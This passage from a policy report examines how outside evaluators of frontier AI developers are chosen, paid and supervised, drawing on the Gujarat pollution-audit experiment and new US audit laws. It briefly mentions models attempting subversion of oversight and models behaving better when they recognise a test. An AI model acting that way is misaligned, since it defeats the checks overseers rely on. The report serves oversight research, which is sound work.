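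Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He was disappointed that Meinke was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts, the monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. The run was reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Neither man identified any request that OpenAI had refused.

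Their factual claims are compatible, because even OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run is one part of one model's training. They disagree about whether evidence from that run is enough, and the answer depends on which of Apollo's four claims is being checked. Records of the run, with the rewards the model received, are the right evidence for whether training encouraged subversion. To find out whether demanding tests bring out subversive behaviour, Apollo mainly needs the model, computing power and time. With transcripts and the monitoring systems, Apollo can partly test whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

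The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is the hardest to test. Apollo would need logs of how OpenAI's staff have used the models and evidence that the monitoring covered all of that use. Details about a single training run cannot provide this, however extensive they are. OpenAI planned the assessment in two stages and had described access only for the first, so it could still provide these records later. If it does not, Apollo will have to leave the claim unresolved.

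In a memo, Nightingale's researchers called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful if people read it correctly. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion, and investors treat this as a bad sign. But a newspaper reader might take "Apollo found no evidence of subversion" as good news even if Apollo had never seen the records that would contain the evidence. Apollo has the right to explain its limits, so it can correct that impression by stating them in the first lines of its report.

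No one had announced a date for Apollo's final report by 4 December. In the meantime, Apollo and OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing a list of what Apollo asked for, what it received, and what OpenAI refused and why.

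## Who should choose, pay and supervise evaluators?

Someone other than the developer should choose and pay the evaluator, and a separate party should recheck part of the evaluator's work. The best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution in India, where such an arrangement cut false reports by about 80 per cent. Frontier AI developers still decide which evaluators get inside access, and they pay some of those evaluators.

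### How an honest evaluator comes to lean

An evaluator who depends on a developer can write a biased report without lying. Every review involves small decisions, such as whether to spend another week on an odd result, whether to write "plausible" or "likely", and whether to argue over a redaction. The evaluator could defend any one of these decisions, but if most of them favor the developer, the report as a whole will be too lenient.

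The developer chooses the evaluators, often pays them, and decides whether to invite them back. That last decision can greatly reduce a critic's work even if the developer never threatens anyone and usually invites critics back. Suppose that a developer invites evaluators back 90 per cent of the time after a friendly report and 60 per cent of the time after a critical one. An evaluator who is always friendly can expect ten engagements in all (1 ÷ 0.1), while one who is always critical can expect two and a half (1 ÷ 0.4), a quarter as much work.

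Closeness to a client may bias auditors even without money. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

The usual warning is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions of dollars from it for consulting. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

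Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid for the ratings and could in effect shop for the one they wanted, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that trace the bias to the business relationship. In one, the team that monitored bundled debts at a rating agency judged them more accurately than the business-minded team that rated them, so better information was available inside the firm. The other compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

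### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, even though its rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But factories that disclosed what they paid for an audit paid 24,000 rupees on average (about $480), less than the cost of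 measuring the pollution properly at most of them. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, about half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
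- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to remeasure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but not which readings the colleges would recheck.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

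Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the rechecks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of these readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the rechecks found only 19 per cent. A reading slightly below the limit protects the factory and attracts less attention than a very low one.

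The pattern held across the other pollutants:

| All pollutants | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Violations that auditors reported as compliant (minimum) | 65% | 14% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it, and is a minimum because it assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation. The earlier worked example supposed that a captured evaluator passes 70 per cent of false claims and an independent one 20 per cent. Gujarat's actual figures were close to these invented ones. Again assuming that no clean reading was reported as a violation, an auditor's report of compliance should have raised the regulator's confidence in a reading from 56 to only 66 per cent under the old rules, and from 62 to 92 per cent under the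 new ones.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so what an auditor reported depended on the terms of the job. The difference did not arise simply because better auditors replaced worse ones, or because extra income made a firm more honest everywhere.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant slightly exceeded the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of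 cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

The experiment has limits. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the affected plants did jump by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had some effect. The changes did not end false reporting. Even under the new rules, auditors put 39 per cent of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the rechecks. The experiment lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors and recheckers to start colluding.

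Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant, including what factories spent to reduce pollution, and the benefit at about $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive.

### How far this carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives should apply to AI evaluators, who also have to choose between accuracy and the client's goodwill. The arrangements are harder to copy, because competent chemists who sample the same chimney will get similar readings and can compare them with a legal limit, while competent evaluators can study the same model and disagree in good faith about whether the risk is "low". Paying evaluators for agreement with a second opinion might then reward them for guessing what the other evaluator would write.

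Parts of an AI evaluation can still have a right answer, and a second team could check them by rerunning a sample of the tests on a saved copy of the model or rereading a sample of the logs. It could also plant faults to test the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. For AI, an outside body might train a concealed bad habit into a test model, or add a few records of serious misbehaviour to a set of logs, and count how many of these faults the evaluator reports.

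Ten planted faults would be enough to tell apart the two evaluators in the worked example. An evaluator who catches 80 per cent of faults would find five or fewer of the ten only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent of the time for one who catches 30 per cent. The test is fair only if the planted faults resemble real ones, and nobody yet knows what the most dangerous faults in a frontier model look like.

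A more basic obstacle is that there are so few reviews to recheck. The Gujarat experiment involved between 34 and 42 audit firms, which took thousands of readings. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in just over 12 months. If each review had had a one in five chance of being rechecked, there would have been a 33 per cent chance that none of them was (0.8⁵). With so few reviews, it would make more sense to recheck every one.

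Random assignment also works somewhat less well when only three or four organisations can do the work, because a developer will soon get the same evaluator again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. This surely applies to a frontier developer, since METR's view of Anthropic's research changed several times as METR learned more. Duflo and colleagues also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American experience suggests this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

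The Indian auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its cleaning equipment for the day and switch it off afterwards. AI evaluators face the same problem with a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and changing who pays the evaluator will not solve it.

The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce with AI developers, because Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down. An accurate report on an AI developer will have less effect if nobody who reads it can impose a penalty.

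### METR's money and METR's access

METR deals with the payment problem by taking no money from AI companies. It relies on donations from foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments.

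This model is less fragile than it was. Donors committed around $71 million in the six months to 14 August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. CNBC (2026) compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Donors may pay their commitments over several years, so the true growth could be smaller.

Donors can bias an evaluator too. METR's donors presumably worry about AI, which could lead it to overstate the risks. There is little sign of this in its reviews, since it has accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all five.

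METR still depends on developers for access to their models and for a significant amount of free use, which supports its own research and engineering as well as its evaluations. If a developer withdrew these, METR's research and engineering would become more expensive and some evaluations would become impossible. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

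Evaluators themselves describe the resulting pressure. As noted earlier, METR admits that it left some unflattering claims out of its study of four developers. METR says the desire for good relations was also one reason it let any company withdraw from the study silently. The companies also removed several details that would have supported METR's main claims.

California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her that they are careful about what they say because they hope the companies will invite them back. Her account is second-hand and the evaluators are unnamed, but it agrees with what METR has written under its own name.

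The pressure may also reach a developer's staff. CNBC reports that two of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

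### Anthropic's evaluator is also its business partner

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. The staff will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models will behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for the work directly because, it said, the work is important and urgent. According to CNBC, the company acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and wrote, "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources."

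An evaluator's other business with an AI developer may create a larger conflict of interest than its fee. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to sell services built on Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on the model, and tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to get Anthropic's coding tool. The companies also planned to invest together in a centre to design new products. Szkutak (2025), in *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*, reports that the deal runs for three years and that Accenture declined to comment on the finances.

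Accenture is therefore Anthropic's customer, sales partner and co-investor, and it also employs Anthropic's evaluators. If Faculty's staff found a serious weakness in Claude, publishing it could make Accenture's services harder to sell. This uncomfortably resembles the position of Arthur Andersen, which also had a more lucrative relationship with the company it was supposed to check.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and a large consulting firm can supply people quickly. Anthropic disclosed who was paying, conceded that the arrangement should not last, and said it was talking to METR and other non-profits that would use their own money to try parts of embedded evaluation. Accenture also has a reputation with other clients to protect. The work may well make Anthropic's models safer, but it is weak evidence for the public until readers can see how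 the fee compares with the value of the partnership, and whether Faculty's evaluators answer to anyone in the joint business group.

### Changing who pays

The mildest change is to pay evaluators in advance, so that they can't lose the money by reporting bad news. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit-rating agencies required upfront payment for ratings. Paying in advance costs a developer almost nothing, but evaluators may still soften their findings in the hope of winning the next contract.

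Koivula and Tlaie would go further and end the commercial tie between developers and evaluators. They propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and decide who qualifies as an evaluator, based partly on their past work and security practices.

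Finding enough qualified people to carry out audits would be harder than finding the money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with limited assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so a single contribution of $10 million would pay for at least 16.

A fund doesn't remove all of a company's influence. Suppose that one of four developers contributes $50 million of a $100 million budget. If it can leave whenever it likes, the fund's managers will hesitate to annoy it. Tying contributions to spending makes this worse, because the companies that spend most may also most need scrutiny. Binding commitments for several years would help, and so would public money. Siegel-Singh wants governments to add to the companies' share, although evaluators would then also have to worry about political changes.

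The fund would also need to be free of industry control from within. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial funding, and Manheim and colleagues have warned about the Forum's influence over standards. A body that sets the rules for who qualifies as an evaluator could exclude the strictest evaluators without discussing any particular report.

Koivula and Tlaie draw on the example of Germany's technical inspection associations (TÜV). After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers. The precedent shows that companies can pay for shared inspection before a law forces them to. But the association also insured the boilers, so it had its own reasons to find faults, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the fund.

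### Changing who chooses

Paying evaluators from a shared pool achieves little if each developer can still pick its own evaluator. Duflo and colleagues make this point about Gujarat, where a factory free to choose could have used the pool to hire the most lenient auditor. Having an outside body assign evaluators removes that choice and makes a favourable result easier to believe, because readers know the developer did not seek out an evaluator likely to give one.

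Assigning evaluators to developers makes for a poorer match between evaluator and task. An organisation that is good at testing for biological weapons may know little about monitoring AI agents. Developers also have legitimate worries about security and about evaluators with ties to competitors. The assigning body could choose at random from evaluators with the right skills and let the developer object to a candidate for stated reasons. If the assigning body published these objections, people would soon notice a company that rejected every strict evaluator.

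Rotation is meant to keep evaluators from growing too comfortable with a developer. Koivula and Tlaie recommend replacing evaluators after a set period, as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued unsuccessfully for compulsory rotation when Congress reformed auditing in 2002. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite a three-year limit, so rotation is no substitute for taking the choice of auditor away from the client. Rotation also wastes knowledge, because an evaluator who needs six months to understand a company and must leave after two years spends a quarter of that time learning.

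### Several evaluators at once

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators. They included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the signatories urged frontier developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that developers give several evaluation groups access on the same terms as the developers' own safety staff.

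Using several groups of evaluators makes it harder for one timid group's report to settle the matter. A group that leaves out an awkward finding risks seeing another publish it. When competent evaluators disagree, readers also learn how much the conclusions depend on judgement.

But extra evaluators are a poor replacement for independent ones. With the figures from the worked example, a false claim has a 70 per cent chance of getting past one captured evaluator, 34 per cent for three and 17 per cent for five (0.7⁵), compared with 20 per cent for a single independent evaluator. A developer would therefore need about five captured evaluators to match one independent one. Even this assumes that they don't all avoid the same subjects, which they probably will if they all want to be invited back.

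Several evaluations also require more scarce specialists, expose confidential material to more people and take more of the developer's staff time. Repeating the work is easiest to justify for the few claims on which a whole risk assessment depends, such as Anthropic's claim that its models are bad at concealment.

According to Jefferson Public Radio, the letter addresses these requests to the companies. A company that agreed to all of them could still decide whom to invite.

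### The evaluators' own interests

An organisation that takes no money from a developer may still employ people who stand to gain from the developer's success. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some skilled evaluators may come from AI companies and hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a developer later. An employee with $2 million in a company's shares would lose $200,000 if a damning report reduced their value by a tenth, which is a larger incentive than an individual could get from most evaluation fees.

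An evaluator's employer could bar staff from assessing any company in which they hold shares, and from joining a developer for a year or two after assessing it. Both rules shrink an already small pool of talent. A specialist who can earn far more at a developer may decide not to become an evaluator if doing so would block that move, and a non-profit can seldom raise salaries enough to compensate. A short waiting period for only the people who led an assessment would deter fewer specialists than a ban on everyone involved.

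Disclosure is easier. An evaluator can publish its funders, its staff's shareholdings and recent employers, and any free services it received without having to turn anyone away, although some people will dislike the loss of privacy. But the conflict remains, and readers have to work out how much it matters. Anyone can look up Accenture's partnership, for example, but they can't tell from it whether Faculty's staff will soften a report.

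Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel through which evaluators could report attempts to interfere, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. This would address pressure that never appears in a contract. It would help less when a developer doesn't invite an evaluator back, because the evaluator would have trouble proving why.

### A board to supervise the evaluators

None of these changes deals with an evaluator who is independent but careless. Manheim and colleagues propose an AI audit standards board, which would set methods for audits and revise them as the technology changes. Raji and colleagues also look to formal oversight of auditors, drawing on finance and other fields. The closest model is the board that the United States created after Enron to oversee auditors of public companies. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates suspected failures and imposes fines.

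A board could settle questions that evaluators now negotiate one contract at a time, such as what to disclose about a redaction. A cautious evaluator could then cite the board's rules when a developer asks for softer wording. The board could also publish disciplinary decisions, which would give people a reason to trust an evaluator they had never heard of.

An AI board would need to check evaluators' work routinely as well as have the power to discipline them. In Gujarat, the regulator could already disqualify dishonest auditors, but nobody routinely remeasured the pollution, so the auditors had little to fear. To make such checks, the board would need its own inspectors with access to the evaluators' working papers and some of the developer's confidential records. This would cost more than writing standards, and each additional inspector might leak confidential information.

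Setting standards too early can also do harm. If a board had fixed a list of required tests in 2024, evaluators might have spent the following years running tests on which models already got near-perfect scores. Small organisations would also struggle with the paperwork, which could leave the market to a few large firms that have other business with developers. Manheim and colleagues want a standing board partly because a fixed set of standards would go out of date. For now, the board could set rules on independence and disclosure, which change slowly, and leave evaluators more freedom in how they test.

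The board would need members who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for developers, for evaluators or for organisations that fund evaluators. A majority from outside AI, such as people with experience of aviation or financial auditing, would have fewer conflicts of interest but depend more on expert advice.

A developer could adopt some of these remedies now by paying in advance, asking a university or a foundation to choose its next evaluator, and publishing the contract. A pool needs several competitors to agree, and a board needs powers that no company can give it. As long as all these remedies are voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can leave the arrangement.

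## Should the law require outside testing?

The law should require outside testing of the largest AI developers, because otherwise a developer with something to hide can refuse it. But the requirement will achieve little if the developer can hire a lenient evaluator and keep the findings private. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That requirement begins in 2028.

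### What a legal duty would add

Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can usually end an evaluation or narrow its terms. Any of the four companies in METR's pilot could have withdrawn silently, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the Act.

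A legal duty also reaches developers that would not volunteer. Suppose three of ten developers have inadequate safeguards, and only one of those three agrees to outside testing. The independent evaluator in the earlier worked example catches 80 per cent of false claims, so voluntary testing would expose 0.8 of the three on average, while compulsory testing would expose 2.4. But if the law let developers hire captured evaluators, who catch only 30 per cent, compulsory testing would expose 0.9, hardly more than voluntary testing by an independent evaluator.

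Evaluators who work under a law also answer to the public more directly than those a company invites, because elected legislators decide what they must examine and who receives their findings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind one of the state's new auditing laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test their models as a performance to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

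Careful developers have a commercial reason to want a mandate, since it imposes the same costs on their rivals. According to CNBC, Anthropic backed California's two auditing bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day the governor signed them. The endorsements suggest that neither company expects the rules to be ruinous, but they could also mean that both find the rules easy to satisfy.

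### Why a mandate might disappoint

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a mandate can weaken cooperation. He and his colleagues concluded that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law. He told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors may then struggle to persuade a company to make more fundamental changes.

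Past outside reviews give this argument some support. Anthropic corrected its first risk report because METR asked an open-ended question and the company's staff chose to investigate. A company that feared a penalty might have let its lawyers draft the shortest defensible answer. But Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while gathering records for an outside reviewer, and a compulsory review would give developers the same reason to look. A mandate also would not prevent a developer from inviting other evaluators on friendlier terms.

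Another objection is that the methods are immature. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, and note that most AI-specific standards predate such systems. Illinois nonetheless tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill to register AI auditors "premature" in the state legislature. According to Citizen Portal, she said that a registry without clear standards would produce audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust".

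The fact that the science of AI risk is unsettled is a good argument against writing a fixed list of tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring any audits. Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether its monitoring was switched on. Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable is much harder, and a law that demanded a confident yes or no would encourage evaluators to claim more than they know.

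Audit fees are small for the companies concerned. Illinois's duty applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company just above that line would pay only about 0.12 per cent of its revenue for a limited audit, even at the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. Finding skilled evaluators is harder than paying the fees. The Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines call for expertise in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, a wide range for a small non-profit to cover. Companies also worry about trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that an "aggressive auditing regime" in an early federal draft could put them at risk.

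A licence or registration can also look like a guarantee of safety. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out California's auditor-registration law, which requires auditors to display a state registration number on their advertisements. Having a number does not mean that the models an auditor audits are safe. California's companion law, SB 813, requires the state to publish a statement that its criteria for evaluators do not endorse any AI system. However, this statement will appear on a government website, where customers who see the advertisements are unlikely to look.

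### What the main regimes require

Rules adopted or proposed by governments by early December 2026 differ greatly in how much they require. The Illinois entry below follows the text of the Act, and the SB 813 entry follows the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The federal proposal's entry follows the bill as introduced, in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Regime | What it requires | Who picks the evaluator | What becomes public | Status |
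|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, subject to exceptions | Developer | Summaries where necessary; the full report goes to the EU's AI Office | Voluntary code under the AI Act, published in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance with the Act's main section | Developer | Summary and redacted audit report | Law; audits from 2028 |
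| California SB 813 | No audit; optional state designation for evaluators | Developer, if it wants an audit | State criteria for evaluators | Law; criteria due by May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | No audit; registration of people who audit compliance with state law | Developer, if it wants an audit | Register of auditors; the audit report goes to the developer | Law; ban on unregistered auditors from 2029 |
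| FRONTIER Act | Yearly compliance audit, plus assessment of the very largest developers by licensed evaluators | Developer hires the compliance auditor | Developer's safety framework; licensed evaluators submit reports to the government | House bill, under revision |
| White House Accord | Nothing binding; encourages use of an outside auditor or evaluator | Company | No settled rule | Voluntary, September 2026 |

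Illinois has the strictest of the rules already in law. An auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also list the auditors' methods, the kinds of information they saw, and any conflicts of interest, which covers much of what Staufer and colleagues want on an audit card. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

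The main weakness is that the auditor checks the developer against a safety framework that the developer wrote. The Act requires the framework to explain how the developer sets its risk thresholds but doesn't say where they should be, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass.

The section that auditors must check also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read broadly, this could require an auditor to consider whether the evidence supports a published rating such as "low". The ban could also deter developers from presenting a narrow audit as a general verdict, as HireVue did. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and careful readers can reasonably disagree about a word like "low".

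Illinois largely lets the developer decide what to redact, though the developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as confidentiality allows. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, which suggests the attorney general might obtain one by other means. Unless that happens, neither the public nor the state can check whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

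The European Union's approach is partly voluntary. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code of Practice offers one way to comply. Developers that sign the Code agree to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. That exception could apply often while good evaluators are scarce. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the American state laws that mainly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

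California's two laws regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. From 2029, only registered auditors may check an AI system's compliance with state law. They may not take on an audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This would probably bar Accenture's staff from auditing Anthropic's compliance with state law, because Accenture has a joint business with Anthropic. Illinois bars an auditor only if the auditor or the developer has a "financial interest" in the other, which might cover only shareholdings.

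The White House Accord is a one-page document that President Trump presented to technology executives in late September. He called it "morally binding", according to CNBC, but a company that ignored it would break no law. Companies that wanted to admit evaluators could cite it, as OpenAI did when it announced its agreements in November. CNBC reports that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, what access they should have or whom they should report to.

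### How a licensed evaluator would work

The FRONTIER Act would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private evaluators that Fathom favours. Fathom, which helped to draft the bill, wants IVOs to compete and improve their methods while the government holds them to a single public standard. Under the bill as introduced in July, the system would work roughly as follows:

1. Congress sets the standard. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, taking into account how likely and how large both are.
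2. A would-be evaluator applies to the Department of Commerce. It explains which tests and measures it would use, how it would keep them up to date, and what it would do about any deficiency.
3. The department grants a licence if the applicant is independent of the AI industry and its plan is adequate.
4. The IVO assesses a very large developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. "Very large" means revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years.
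5. The IVO submits its report and recommends corrections.
6. The department revokes the licence if the IVO loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or relies on obsolete methods. It also does so if a model that the IVO verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer failed to act on adequate advice.

The last rule gives evaluators a direct reason to deliver bad news. An IVO that overlooks a serious weakness to please a developer could lose its whole business. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it can adapt as methods improve. He would rather have the law license evaluators than set detailed technical standards.

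But revocation works only if failures are discovered, so the department would also need to recheck some of the IVOs' work routinely, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The exemption could encourage IVOs to list every weakness they can think of, so that they can later claim to have warned the developer. And if developers could choose their own IVO, a licence would not stop them from looking for the most lenient one.

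The standard would give elected politicians a say in how much risk is acceptable, which voluntary testing cannot do. But like other cost-benefit tests, it sets no upper limit on risk. A model likely to bring $200 billion in benefits could pass despite a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $100 billion. The standard would also require IVOs to estimate a model's benefits as well as its risks.

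The bill's future is uncertain. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, released an outline that would let states keep more protective laws. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet out. Jay Obernolte, the other lead sponsor, hoped to pass his summer AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to start again. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in frontier safety rules from both parties, but expects the timing to be hard to predict with Congress and the White House under different parties (*Priorities And Prospects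 For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### Could an audit protect a developer in court?

California has adopted a milder version of the idea. Under SB 813, evaluators can apply for designation as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the state must create procedures for suspending or ending that designation. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fees do not depend on the result.

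The law may also give companies a reason to use these evaluators. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit conducted under a standard identified by the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A law-firm article on Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. It recommends that companies decide deliberately whether to undergo voluntary audits, because an audit may give them some protection.

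Earlier versions of the bill went further. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a 2025 version would have had private organisations certify that developers exercised "heightened care". LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a draft that might have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over certified models. The final law leaves the decision to the court.

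There is a reasonable case for giving an audit some weight. A court deciding whether a company was careless should want to know whether it asked a competent outsider to look for faults. The promise of some legal credit might also persuade reluctant companies to let evaluators in. The provision could also hurt a company, since a victim's lawyers could use the audit report as evidence if it warned of a weakness and the company did nothing.

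A weak audit could protect a company legally as well as protect its reputation. The provision refers only to an audit having taken place, not to its findings. The law defines a covered audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and those controls may have little to do with what caused the harm. PwC's checks at Facebook had a similar limitation.

An example shows how this could make the public less safe. Suppose that a missing safeguard exposes a developer to $10 million in expected damages, and that adding the safeguard would cost $9 million. The developer saves money by adding it. Now suppose that a $500,000 audit misses the gap but leads courts to award less, so that expected damages fall to $8 million. Buying the audit and leaving out the safeguard would then cost the developer $8.5 million, which is less than the cost of the safeguard, even though the expected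 harm to other people is still $10 million.

Lawmakers could reduce this danger by letting a developer cite an audit in court only if it had published the report and acted on the findings. A judge could also give less weight to a narrow audit, or to one by an evaluator with other business at stake. Without such limits, developers would have a new reason to prefer the cheapest audit that qualifies. The effect on catastrophic risks is harder to predict. The damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything a developer owns, in which case liability would do little to deter the developer, with or without an audit.

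Evaluators may want legal protection too. According to IAPP, the June 2026 draft of the federal proposal included a liability shield for IVOs. A single lawsuit could bankrupt a small non-profit, so evaluators may need some protection to stay in the field. But a complete shield would remove one reason to be careful, and the threat of losing a licence would have to replace it.

### What California's panel proposed

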